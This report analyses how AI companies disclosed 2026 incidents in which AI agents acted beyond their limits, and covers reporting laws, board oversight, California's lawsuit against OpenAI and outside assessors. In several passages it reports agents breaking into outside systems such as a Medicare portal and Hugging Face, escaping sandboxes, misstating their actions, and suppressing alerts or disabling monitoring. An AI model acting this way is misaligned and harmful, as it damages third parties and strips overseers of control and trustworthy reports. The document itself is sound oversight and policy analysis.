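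The government also performed poorly. It never noticed the intruder, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Once the news reached an inbox, the government took longer to pass it to its own cyber security coordinator than Anthropic took in July to find three break-ins, notify the organisations it could reach and tell the public. OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6 that its response had not been good enough.

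### Three delays with different causes

A single count of days lumps together three delays, and different people are responsible for each.

The time between an event and its detection measures how well a company monitors its systems. In the Medicare case, it was 54 days. OpenAI found the break-in by searching its records of what the agent did, but nobody had looked at the right records in June.

The time between detection and telling the victim shows whether a company has a working procedure for warning outsiders. That procedure needs someone who is responsible for finding the right contact and allowed to write to them before the lawyers have settled every detail. In this case, notification took 29 days. ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed this to "validating and investigating the facts".

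The time from that warning to publication is harder to judge. A long gap can be responsible, because the victim may ask for silence while it repairs the flaw, but it can also protect somebody's reputation. In the Medicare case the gap was 14 days, and the government mostly controlled it. The released messages show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the break-in before they were ready.

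The table shows the same three intervals for the other cases, counted from when the AI company itself knew. Where hackers broke into the AI company, "those affected" are its users, customers or partners.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to telling those affected | Telling them to publication | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 54 days | 29 days | 14 days | Australian government |
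| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9 days from the first access | Same day | 1 day | Hugging Face; OpenAI then admitted its role |
| Test break-ins (Anthropic) | Up to about three months | 3 days, for the organisations it could reach | 3 days | Anthropic |
| Hacktron (OpenAI) | Hours, because the intruders reported it | Unknown | Unknown; 54 days after Hacktron's report | Hacktron and the press |
| Cathedral (Anthropic) | Unknown; monitoring flagged part of it | Unknown | Unknown; about three weeks after Cathedral's report | Washington Post |
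| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Unknown; 14 days at most | Unknown | Unknown | Bloomberg |
| 2023 intrusion (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 | Unknown; about 15 months after it told staff | New York Times |

The public first heard from the AI company in only one of the seven cases, Anthropic's test break-ins. Anthropic looked for those because OpenAI had just made its own attack public. In the other six, the news came from a victim, the intruders or a newspaper.

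The unknown entries are mostly for cases where somebody broke into the company's own systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have been fairly open about harm their agents did to others, perhaps because the victims could have made it public anyway, but they have said much less about whom they told when they were attacked themselves.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face much more quickly than it contacted the Australian government. It had a stronger reason to hurry, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack and stolen credentials might still have worked. The Medicare break-in was almost two months old when OpenAI found it, and nobody outside the company knew about it. A company with a sound procedure would have notified both victims at a similar speed.

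Other companies besides OpenAI have been slow to detect incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, mentions a made-up tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on July 18. Anthropic did not detect it for 72 days, although it had promised broader monitoring at the end of July. The same piece says Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. That is one of the few dated facts about Google, though a single line in a vendor's article is thin evidence.

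Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI agents, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. The Medicare case took 97 days. The count omits incidents that nobody has disclosed, so the true delays could be much longer. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause.

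### The 2023 intrusion

OpenAI kept quiet longest about the oldest case in the table, the theft of details about GPT-4. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and had informed the board, but had not told the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had stolen nothing belonging to customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

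The first reason is a fair one for not telling customers, since a customer who has lost nothing has little to do. The second is weaker, because hackers can hide who they work for and the FBI is better placed than an AI company to find out. OpenAI didn't report the intrusion, so its belief about the hacker went untested, and other AI companies lost a chance to check whether the same person had broken into their systems.

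### What the law requires

Four sets of rules come closest to covering such incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU Code of Practice explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duty under the EU's AI Act to report serious incidents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to report important cyber incidents since 2023.

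| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A "critical safety incident": three kinds that require actual harm, plus certain deceptive behaviour by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Only through anonymised yearly summaries |
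| RAISE Act (New York) | The same definition | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Not directly; the office issues yearly reports |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No duty to publish |
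| SEC rule | A cyber incident on a listed company's systems that matters to investors | 4 business days after the company judges it material | Investors, through a public filing | Yes, unless the US Attorney General approves a delay |

The EU Code requires the most detail. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports must include a timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the model's role and the root cause. Companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act's reporting duty still applies to Meta.

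The SEC rule is the only one that reliably informs the public, but it did not apply to the cases in the table because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies at the time. Anthropic would fall under it after its planned share sale. The rule covers only harm to a company's own systems and information. OpenAI's agents took over a cluster of its research machines on July 19. If OpenAI had been listed, it would have had to decide whether that was material. It would have had to assess the damage to Hugging Face only where that damage could hurt OpenAI itself.

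SB 53 requires developers to report theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign state could therefore copy the weights of the most capable model, and the developer would not have to tell California until the thief used the copy to injure someone or cause a catastrophe. The law's definition of a reportable incident also leaves out source code and training methods, so the Hacktron intrusion would not have counted even if it had been hostile. In the EU, theft of weights can count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories of the Code must report within five days.

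Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, argue that theft of a model should trigger a report even if it causes no harm. They point out that if developers report only deaths and enormous damage, officials learn only about incidents they could have read about in the news. California probably set a high threshold to spare companies paperwork and to avoid receiving too many trivial reports, but theft of model weights would be rare, and a short form would be enough to report it.

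### The two OpenAI cases under these rules

Arnold and Llerena considered whether SB 53 covers the attack on Hugging Face and found that it arguably doesn't. Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out the three categories of incident that depend on harm. The fourth category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

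The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it is debatable whether they deceived anyone or just used every means available. The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, because its test was meant to measure hacking inside a sealed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The catastrophe condition is the hardest to meet, because an attack that causes limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than the mass casualties the law was written to address.

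Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before METR and Redwood published their review of the transcripts. The review found that some agents misstated what they had done, which slightly strengthens the argument for deception but not the argument for the last condition. California officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation afterwards.

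The Medicare case is even further from SB 53's threshold. The test involved finding health statistics, so OpenAI clearly hadn't designed it to provoke a break-in. But no public account describes the agent trying to deceive OpenAI, and reading unpublished statistics on an Australian server hardly shows a higher risk of catastrophe. New York's law will use the same definition, and Illinois's SB 315 uses it too, so the result would be the same under both.

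Europe's rules are less clear about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. A break-in by a model may count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but this one did little damage and the portal was outside the EU. If the five-day limit had applied from August 11, OpenAI would have had to report by August 16, more than three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia.

None of the four rules requires a developer to notify the organisation its agent broke into. Reports under the California and New York rules go to state offices, those under the European rule go to the AI Office, and SEC disclosures go to investors. Ordinary data-breach laws don't fill this gap, because they mostly require whoever holds personal data to warn the people it concerns. In the Medicare case, that duty would have fallen to Services Australia, which didn't know about the break-in, and the portal held no personal data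 anyway.

Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that a developer must decide whether a model deceived it, and whether catastrophe has become more likely, before it can know whether these laws require a report. Officials want the report partly to help answer those same questions. Arnold and Llerena propose triggers that are easier to recognise, such as an unexpected event, a sign of advanced hacking ability or a security failure. Under any of these, OpenAI would have had to report both cases.

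### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

There are good reasons to delay announcing an incident. Publishing a flaw before it is fixed shows other attackers what to exploit, which partly explains why Hacktron stayed silent for so long. Publicity can also spoil a police investigation. If OpenAI had announced the hidden recorder on the day its staff found it, whoever planted it would have had nine days' warning before the FBI made its arrest.

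The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that reports will be unreliable if the deadline assumes the company already knows the root cause. The Forum is an industry body whose members would have to write those reports, but it is right that early explanations of complicated attacks are often wrong. In late August, OpenAI and the outside reviewers still disagreed about why the agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

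These reasons apply to telling the public, and some apply to a full report to the authorities. They rarely justify not telling the victim, who is usually the one who can fix the flaw, change the passwords and look for other intruders. Until September 10, Services Australia could do none of this, and anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. Tony Burke, the Australian home affairs minister, claimed that the time between when a flaw is detected and when attackers use it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, HeadTopics reports. Even if the true figure is ten times that, or about four days, 29 days is too long to wait before telling the victim.

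OpenAI's explanation that it was checking the facts is less convincing because the checking did not save Services Australia any work. The agency still had to confirm the flaw itself, and did so four days after opening the email, with a weekend in between. Some delay was understandable, since OpenAI was searching billions of runs and may have had many suspicious cases to sort through. But it could have sent a short warning in August saying that one of its models appeared to have run commands on the portal and that details would follow. A false alarm would have meant a few days of work for the agency.

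Arnold and Llerena suggest much the same for reports to the government, with a simple notice first and a thorough account once the emergency is over. They would allow longer deadlines for most events, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, and keep short deadlines for the few that need police or other emergency help. That seems reasonable for regulators, who rarely have to act within hours. But victims do have to act quickly, so New York's 72 hours would be a fairer limit for warning them.

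### Sharing among the companies

Developers can also warn each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws that let people bypass a model's safeguards, threats of unauthorised access to models, and capabilities, including hacking, that could cause large-scale harm. The members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not a member. Members may use the shared information only for safety and security.

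The Forum distinguishes such sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a specific event. It warns that companies will share less if telling a rival something can trigger a legal duty to report. That risk is real, but companies could also use it as an excuse to keep serious incidents among themselves. A law could avoid the problem by basing the duty on the incident itself, so that telling a rival would not affect whether a company must report it.

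The Forum says that its first year led to concrete security improvements at member firms, but doesn't describe any. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all members, but in the 2026 incidents this doesn't seem to have led any of them to warn the others about Irregular's test environments. A badly configured test machine doesn't clearly fit any of the agreement's three categories, so the members may not have thought to share it. Or none of them may have noticed the problem yet, in which case no agreement could have helped.

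### Towards a duty to report

For now, companies mostly set their own rules for reporting incidents. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found none. OpenAI introduced a disclosure policy in November 2026, but it can rewrite that policy. Fischer and Presta (2026) noted in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of that month that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

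In the United States, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. This followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the case to the government on its own initiative, but it did so months after the first applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an official is now designing a process for such reports and that three federal agencies have published voluntary practices. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in the country's rules.

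Australia has gone furthest in its promises. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes softer wording from the recommendation, which is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The legislation is due in 2027, and the reporting deadline is still undecided. HeadTopics reports that companies which report on time can expect some protection from penalties. This protection is sensible because companies would have a reason to stop looking for incidents if they expected a fine for each one they found.

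The government has published the recommendations but not the findings behind them. According to its *Terms of Reference*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with several agencies, including Services Australia, which had left OpenAI's email unread for a day and a half. Without the findings, outsiders can't tell how critically the reviewers assessed the government's own conduct.

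No one has established whether OpenAI broke the law. Marles said in September that the case raised that question, and HeadTopics later reported that the agent had broken no current law. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Without waiting for a law, both could commit now to warning any organisation within 72 hours of discovering that their agents have broken into it, and to publishing the dates afterwards.

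## Board oversight at OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's lawsuit

OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after an alert in June 2026, then restarted the tests in July before the leaders responsible for incident response knew about the agents' message board. A company's directors can overrule such decisions. Much of what OpenAI's directors are allowed to do is public, but outsiders know very little about what the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic have heard about security, or how they responded. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the case could make some of the company's internal records public.

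### What a board can do about security

Directors usually meet only a few times a year, so they can't run a security team. They can do five other things, and each should leave a record.

| What the board can do | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|
| Set the company's tolerance for risk | A dated resolution, for example that no hacking test may run without live monitoring |
| Receive reports that bypass management | A report that security staff or an outside tester sent straight to directors |
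| Question the security chief | Minutes of a session without the chief executive, with the questions and answers |
| Fund fixes | A budget tied to a list of flaws, and a later report on which ones staff closed |
| Delay a release | A written decision with the reason, the condition for lifting the delay, and evidence that the company met it |

The line "the committee discussed cybersecurity" in board minutes shows only that the subject came up. More useful minutes might record that a director asked which tests ran without monitoring, that the security chief named two, and that the board told him to stop both by Friday. Someone could then check whether the tests had stopped.

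Reports that bypass management matter most, because directors can't do the rest well without accurate information. Executives write much of what directors read, and they have launch dates to meet. Suppose the security team finds that one hacking test in five runs unmonitored. An executive might change this to the true but much less alarming "monitoring covers most tests" before it reaches the board.

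### OpenAI's two boards

Since October 2025 a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that builds and sells the models. Each has its own board, and the Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Rob Bonta, who supervises charities in California as the state's attorney general, agreed not to object to this structure in return for promises OpenAI made in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware set similar conditions, including advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

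The memorandum's most unusual term requires the company's board to consider only OpenAI's mission when it decides safety and security questions, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If directors had discussed the July restart, they could have considered the danger to outside firms but not the revenue lost by launching late. The rule is hard to enforce because the mission is so broad that a director who wants to move fast can always argue that humanity gains from getting a better model sooner.

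The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company handles safety and security when it develops and releases models. It can demand protective measures, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all of the company's board meetings, and he receives the information the company's directors regularly get, along with anything else they receive about AI safety and security.

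The committee has strong formal powers, but it is unclear how far they extend. The memorandum mentions halting releases, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in internal tests. The committee can probably intervene in tests too, because its remit includes development, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines the committee's right of approval. It is even less clear who oversees ordinary security, such as the forum login that let Hacktron reach the company's code. The memorandum also requires an Audit & Risk Committee at the company, which might oversee ordinary security. Unless the directors have settled which committee is responsible, each may assume the other is checking, much as Anthropic and Irregular apparently did with their test machines.

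Kolter's right to information has a similar weakness. He receives what the company's board receives, so if executives don't tell that board about a problem, he may not hear of it either. The memorandum doesn't give security staff a direct way to report to the committee.

The two boards also have mostly the same members. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also serve on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website. As Foundation directors, these nine check decisions they may have approved as company directors.

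### Advocates grade the first year

Not For Private Gain (2026), written by lawyers at two advocacy groups, compares OpenAI's conduct with its promises. It describes the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but finds OpenAI compliant, or presumes it to be, on most points. It rates three promises "potentially noncompliant": the rule about considering only the mission, the resources owed to the Foundation, and the independence of most company directors.

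The first rating is based mainly on the year's incidents, which are weak evidence. A bad outcome doesn't show that directors considered profit, and nobody has shown that they discussed the tests at all.

The point about resources is stronger. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee does lack staff, the Foundation is partly responsible, because it could have insisted on getting them.

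Some directors' business ties make their independence harder to judge. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined OpenAI's board in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Such customers might want new models quickly, but they also have good reason to want them secure. Personal investments are harder to defend. According to the report card, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

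The report card is harsher overall. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and that it has dismantled several safety teams. Some of its criticism is overstated. It says OpenAI added "at the last minute" a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, but that director, Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined about six weeks before the deadline. The report card also says OpenAI removed safety from its mission, while Not For Private Gain found the mission unchanged since the restructuring. Both could be accurate, because the first claim concerns the wording of a mission statement, while the memorandum protects the text in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation.

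The report card's site doesn't say at the top who wrote it, but it mentions their May 2026 letter to Bonta. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, sent him a letter that month asking him to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). If the coalition produced the report card, it was grading an agreement it already wanted changed.

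OpenAI's best evidence of board oversight is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. Testimony in court counts for more than a press statement, and his shows that the committee sometimes uses its powers. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why. Executives may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for things they could easily accept.

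OpenAI has also said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The committee is the right body to oversee it, provided it also examines whether it should have heard about the earlier warnings.

A lack of oversight is easiest for outsiders to see in risk tolerance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, calls for a review at least once a year. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI last updated it in April 2025. In the framework, OpenAI put off setting safeguards for models with "critical" abilities until one was close. It then classed its model Astra as critical for hacking before it had updated the framework. A board that took this part of its job seriously would have asked for those safeguards while there was still time to debate them. OpenAI paused some work on Astra and promised an update in August,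 after the attack.

### Anthropic's board, its Trust and the prospectus

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, has limited independence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders hold a special class of share and can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. He expects the Trust to run the company only once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety.

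Ordinary investors will have little influence over Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports the prospectus's milder warning that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. Investors can't easily punish directors for delaying a profitable model, which may help security, but they also can't easily remove directors who neglect it.

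Anthropic treats security as a serious business risk in its prospectus. It warns that hackers could reach information about its finances and models, as well as users' personal data, CBS News reports. The possible attackers include states, insiders, and people who apply for jobs under a false identity. Anthropic also cites the recent cybersecurity incidents to show what can go wrong when AI acts with more autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

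Such warnings protect a company against later complaints from investors that it hid the danger. They are weak evidence about its defences, since nearly every large company could truthfully write that hackers might get in. They also don't identify who is responsible, and it isn't clear which Anthropic director or board committee would have to explain, for example, why a supplier's software could reach staff messages.

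OpenAI's committee has written authority to stop a release. Anthropic's Trust isn't known to have that power, so its influence depends on the directors it appoints and on what it learns from its regular briefings. Anthropic would look better on this point if it published how often the briefings happen and whether the Trust has ever asked for a change.

### What listed companies have to say each year

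Anthropic will have to disclose more about oversight once its shares are publicly traded. Since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to describe in their annual reports how the board oversees cyber risk, which committee is responsible, if any, and how directors learn about those risks. Companies must also describe management's role and the relevant expertise of the managers in charge, and say whether they use outside assessors and have a process for risks from suppliers. These requirements apply to annual reports, so a company can leave this information out of its prospectus.

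A typical statement might read, "The audit committee oversees cybersecurity risk and receives regular updates from management." Anthropic could have truthfully published that sentence both the day before and the day after Cathedral's intrusion.

The rule encourages such wording because it requires companies to describe their procedures, not their results. The SEC dropped proposals from the final version that would have made companies disclose how often the board discusses cybersecurity and whether any director has expertise in it. Lawyers also have good reason to remove details. A promise to brief directors every month can become evidence against the company if it misses a briefing, and a precise description of weak points would help attackers.

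The statements still have some value because they can show which committee is responsible, and a company can face legal action if they are false. They would be much more useful if companies added dates and decisions. For instance, a company could say, while telling attackers almost nothing, that its committee met the security chief six times without other executives present and delayed one product until staff had fixed a flaw.

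### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. The 31-page complaint centres on the July attack, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and let agents into other organisations' systems, breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

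Bonta is suing both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to supervise the company. The other defendants are 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later.

No court has ruled on any of these claims. They are allegations that still have to be proven, though some are much better supported than others.

| Allegation | Public support for it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI admits it |
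| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI told it so; the list isn't public |
| The attack was foreseeable | Staff saw related activity from May, but a court must decide what they should have expected |
| OpenAI misled the public about its controls | OpenAI admits that monitors which read agents' reasoning did not run on these tests; much depends on the exact promises |
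| OpenAI discourages staff from speaking up | Little public detail |
| OpenAI's culture puts growth before safety | Employees' emails and recollections support it, but it is also a judgement |

Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". That is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK stresses that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that only escaped its sandbox might count the same as the attack on Hugging Face. The state says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about the cases, so the state may not know how serious most of them were.

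The state also overstates or blurs at least one point. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta's office refers to access to government databases storing sensitive health information. If this means the Australian Medicare portal, the phrase makes the incident sound worse than the known facts, because OpenAI found no evidence that its agent read patient records there.

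Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI". According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), his complaint also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. This may be the most worrying fact in the case for a board, because directors who rely on a monitoring report need to know whether the agents could have altered what the monitors recorded.

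California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would pay $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court also counted misleading statements. The order matters more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) explains that it could force OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments. OpenAI would have to comply with a court order, whereas it can change its own policies whenever it likes.

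OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

The objection that OpenAI was singled out is partly fair, because Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into outside organisations and California has not brought a similar case against either company. But it has no bearing on the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own controls, and a prosecutor with limited staff can reasonably start with the case that looks most serious. Bonta also has his own interests, since he approved OpenAI's structure a year earlier and has faced pressure from critics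 of that decision.

### What court-ordered disclosure could reveal

Discovery is the process before a US civil trial in which each side can demand documents from the other, ask written questions that the other must answer under oath, and question witnesses. It matters here because the state has seen very little so far. California says in the complaint, which The Vanguard USA quotes from CyberScoop, that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative, and outsiders can't judge this without seeing the exchange.

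Much of the complaint therefore repeats what OpenAI and outside researchers had already published. It adds little independent evidence about OpenAI's security, apart from the figure of 80.

Discovery could produce the list behind that figure, the messages in which staff discussed the June alert, and whatever executives wrote before they restarted the tests. It could also produce the Safety and Security Committee's papers and minutes, which would show whether the directors heard about the message board in May, in June, or only after Hugging Face announced the attack. Emails between security staff and executives could show whether anyone asked for more monitoring and who refused to pay for it.

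The case between Musk and Altman is a good precedent because it brought out Kolter's account of the two delays, which OpenAI had not volunteered, and much of what is known about directors' investments.

Still, the public may see only a small part of the material. Judges often let companies keep trade secrets and security details confidential, and lawyers exchange many documents that are never filed in court. OpenAI can try to withhold work done for its lawyers, possibly including some by the security firm CrowdStrike. The two sides could also settle before trial. If they do, Bonta should insist on publishing a chronology of what directors knew.

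### Did OpenAI's board fail?

Critics can fault the board because employees warned it about weak security for years, little changed, and outsiders then accessed the company's code while its agents attacked another firm.

The weak part of this argument is its assumption that the people who received the warnings were the ones who failed to act. Reuters' sources said staff had taken concerns to the board since before ChatGPT's release, and Leopold Aschenbrenner gave his 2023 memo to some directors. But OpenAI replaced most of its directors after the dispute over Altman's dismissal in November 2023, and the Safety and Security Committee received its current authority only in September 2024. The employees' emails about poor monitoring, seen by the New York Times, went to top executives, and nobody has publicly reported that they reached the board.

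The claim that little changed is also uncertain. OpenAI says it has restricted access to its most sensitive work, but does not say whether directors asked for this. A board can also examine a warning honestly and decide that another risk needs the money more, and that decision may turn out badly without having been careless.

A better-supported criticism is that serious warnings weren't passed far enough up the company. If even the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board on July 7, the directors probably didn't either. No board can follow every alert, but an agent had reached the internet without permission about six weeks before the restart. A board that had asked for prompt reports of such escapes should have heard about this one in time to ask questions. Setting up that reporting is the directors' job, so ignorance would not fully excuse them.

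Delaware law governs the duties of both OpenAI boards. It generally holds directors liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, for example by setting up no reporting system at all or deliberately ignoring clear warnings.

To judge OpenAI's directors fairly, an outsider would need the papers they received between late May and July 7, the date each director saw them, and any decisions they made. If a paper described agents reaching the internet and the board approved the restart without conditions, the critics would be right. If no such paper existed, the outsider would need to know whether executives withheld the information or the board never asked for it. The outsider would also need the records from after July 20, which would show whether directors demanded a complete list of running models before staff found another version of the attacking model on July 29.

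Anthropic should have to answer the same questions. Its Trust was entitled to regular briefings from April. That month, unauthorised people began using Mythos Preview, and one of Anthropic's models first broke into a real organisation during a test. Nobody outside the company knows when the Trust or the board learned of the first of these incidents, or whether either asked how suppliers' access worked before Cathedral exploited it in the autumn.

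Both companies could publish these dates without revealing technical secrets. OpenAI could include them in the public report on progress towards its mission, which the memorandum requires at least once a year.

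## Outside assessors and auditors: OpenAI's pilot and the laws on audits

On November 16, 2026, the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside it as embedded assessors. Embedded assessors evaluate a company from inside, with access to some of its internal systems, documents and staff. They could see records that the public may otherwise get only through a court, if at all. How much they can tell the public about OpenAI's security depends on what the company lets them examine and publish.

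### Four assessments of model behaviour

The pilot covers model alignment (how far a model does what its developers intend), safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI chose METR, which had already studied the Hugging Face attack, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo tests whether models work against the people who control them, Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model, and Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how models behave. The blogger thezvi quotes most of the pilot's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

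| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would the safeguards notice? | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for redactions |
| Goodfire | What goes wrong inside a model during training, and how can OpenAI correct it? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not defined further | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |
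| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce bad behaviour that its own tests missed? | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings public after redaction |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests of alignment? | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

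Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run, so it can look for problems that OpenAI didn't think of. But OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey of bad behaviour METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

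Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work. That work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little independent evidence.

### Talking to staff, publishing and conflicts of interest

OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

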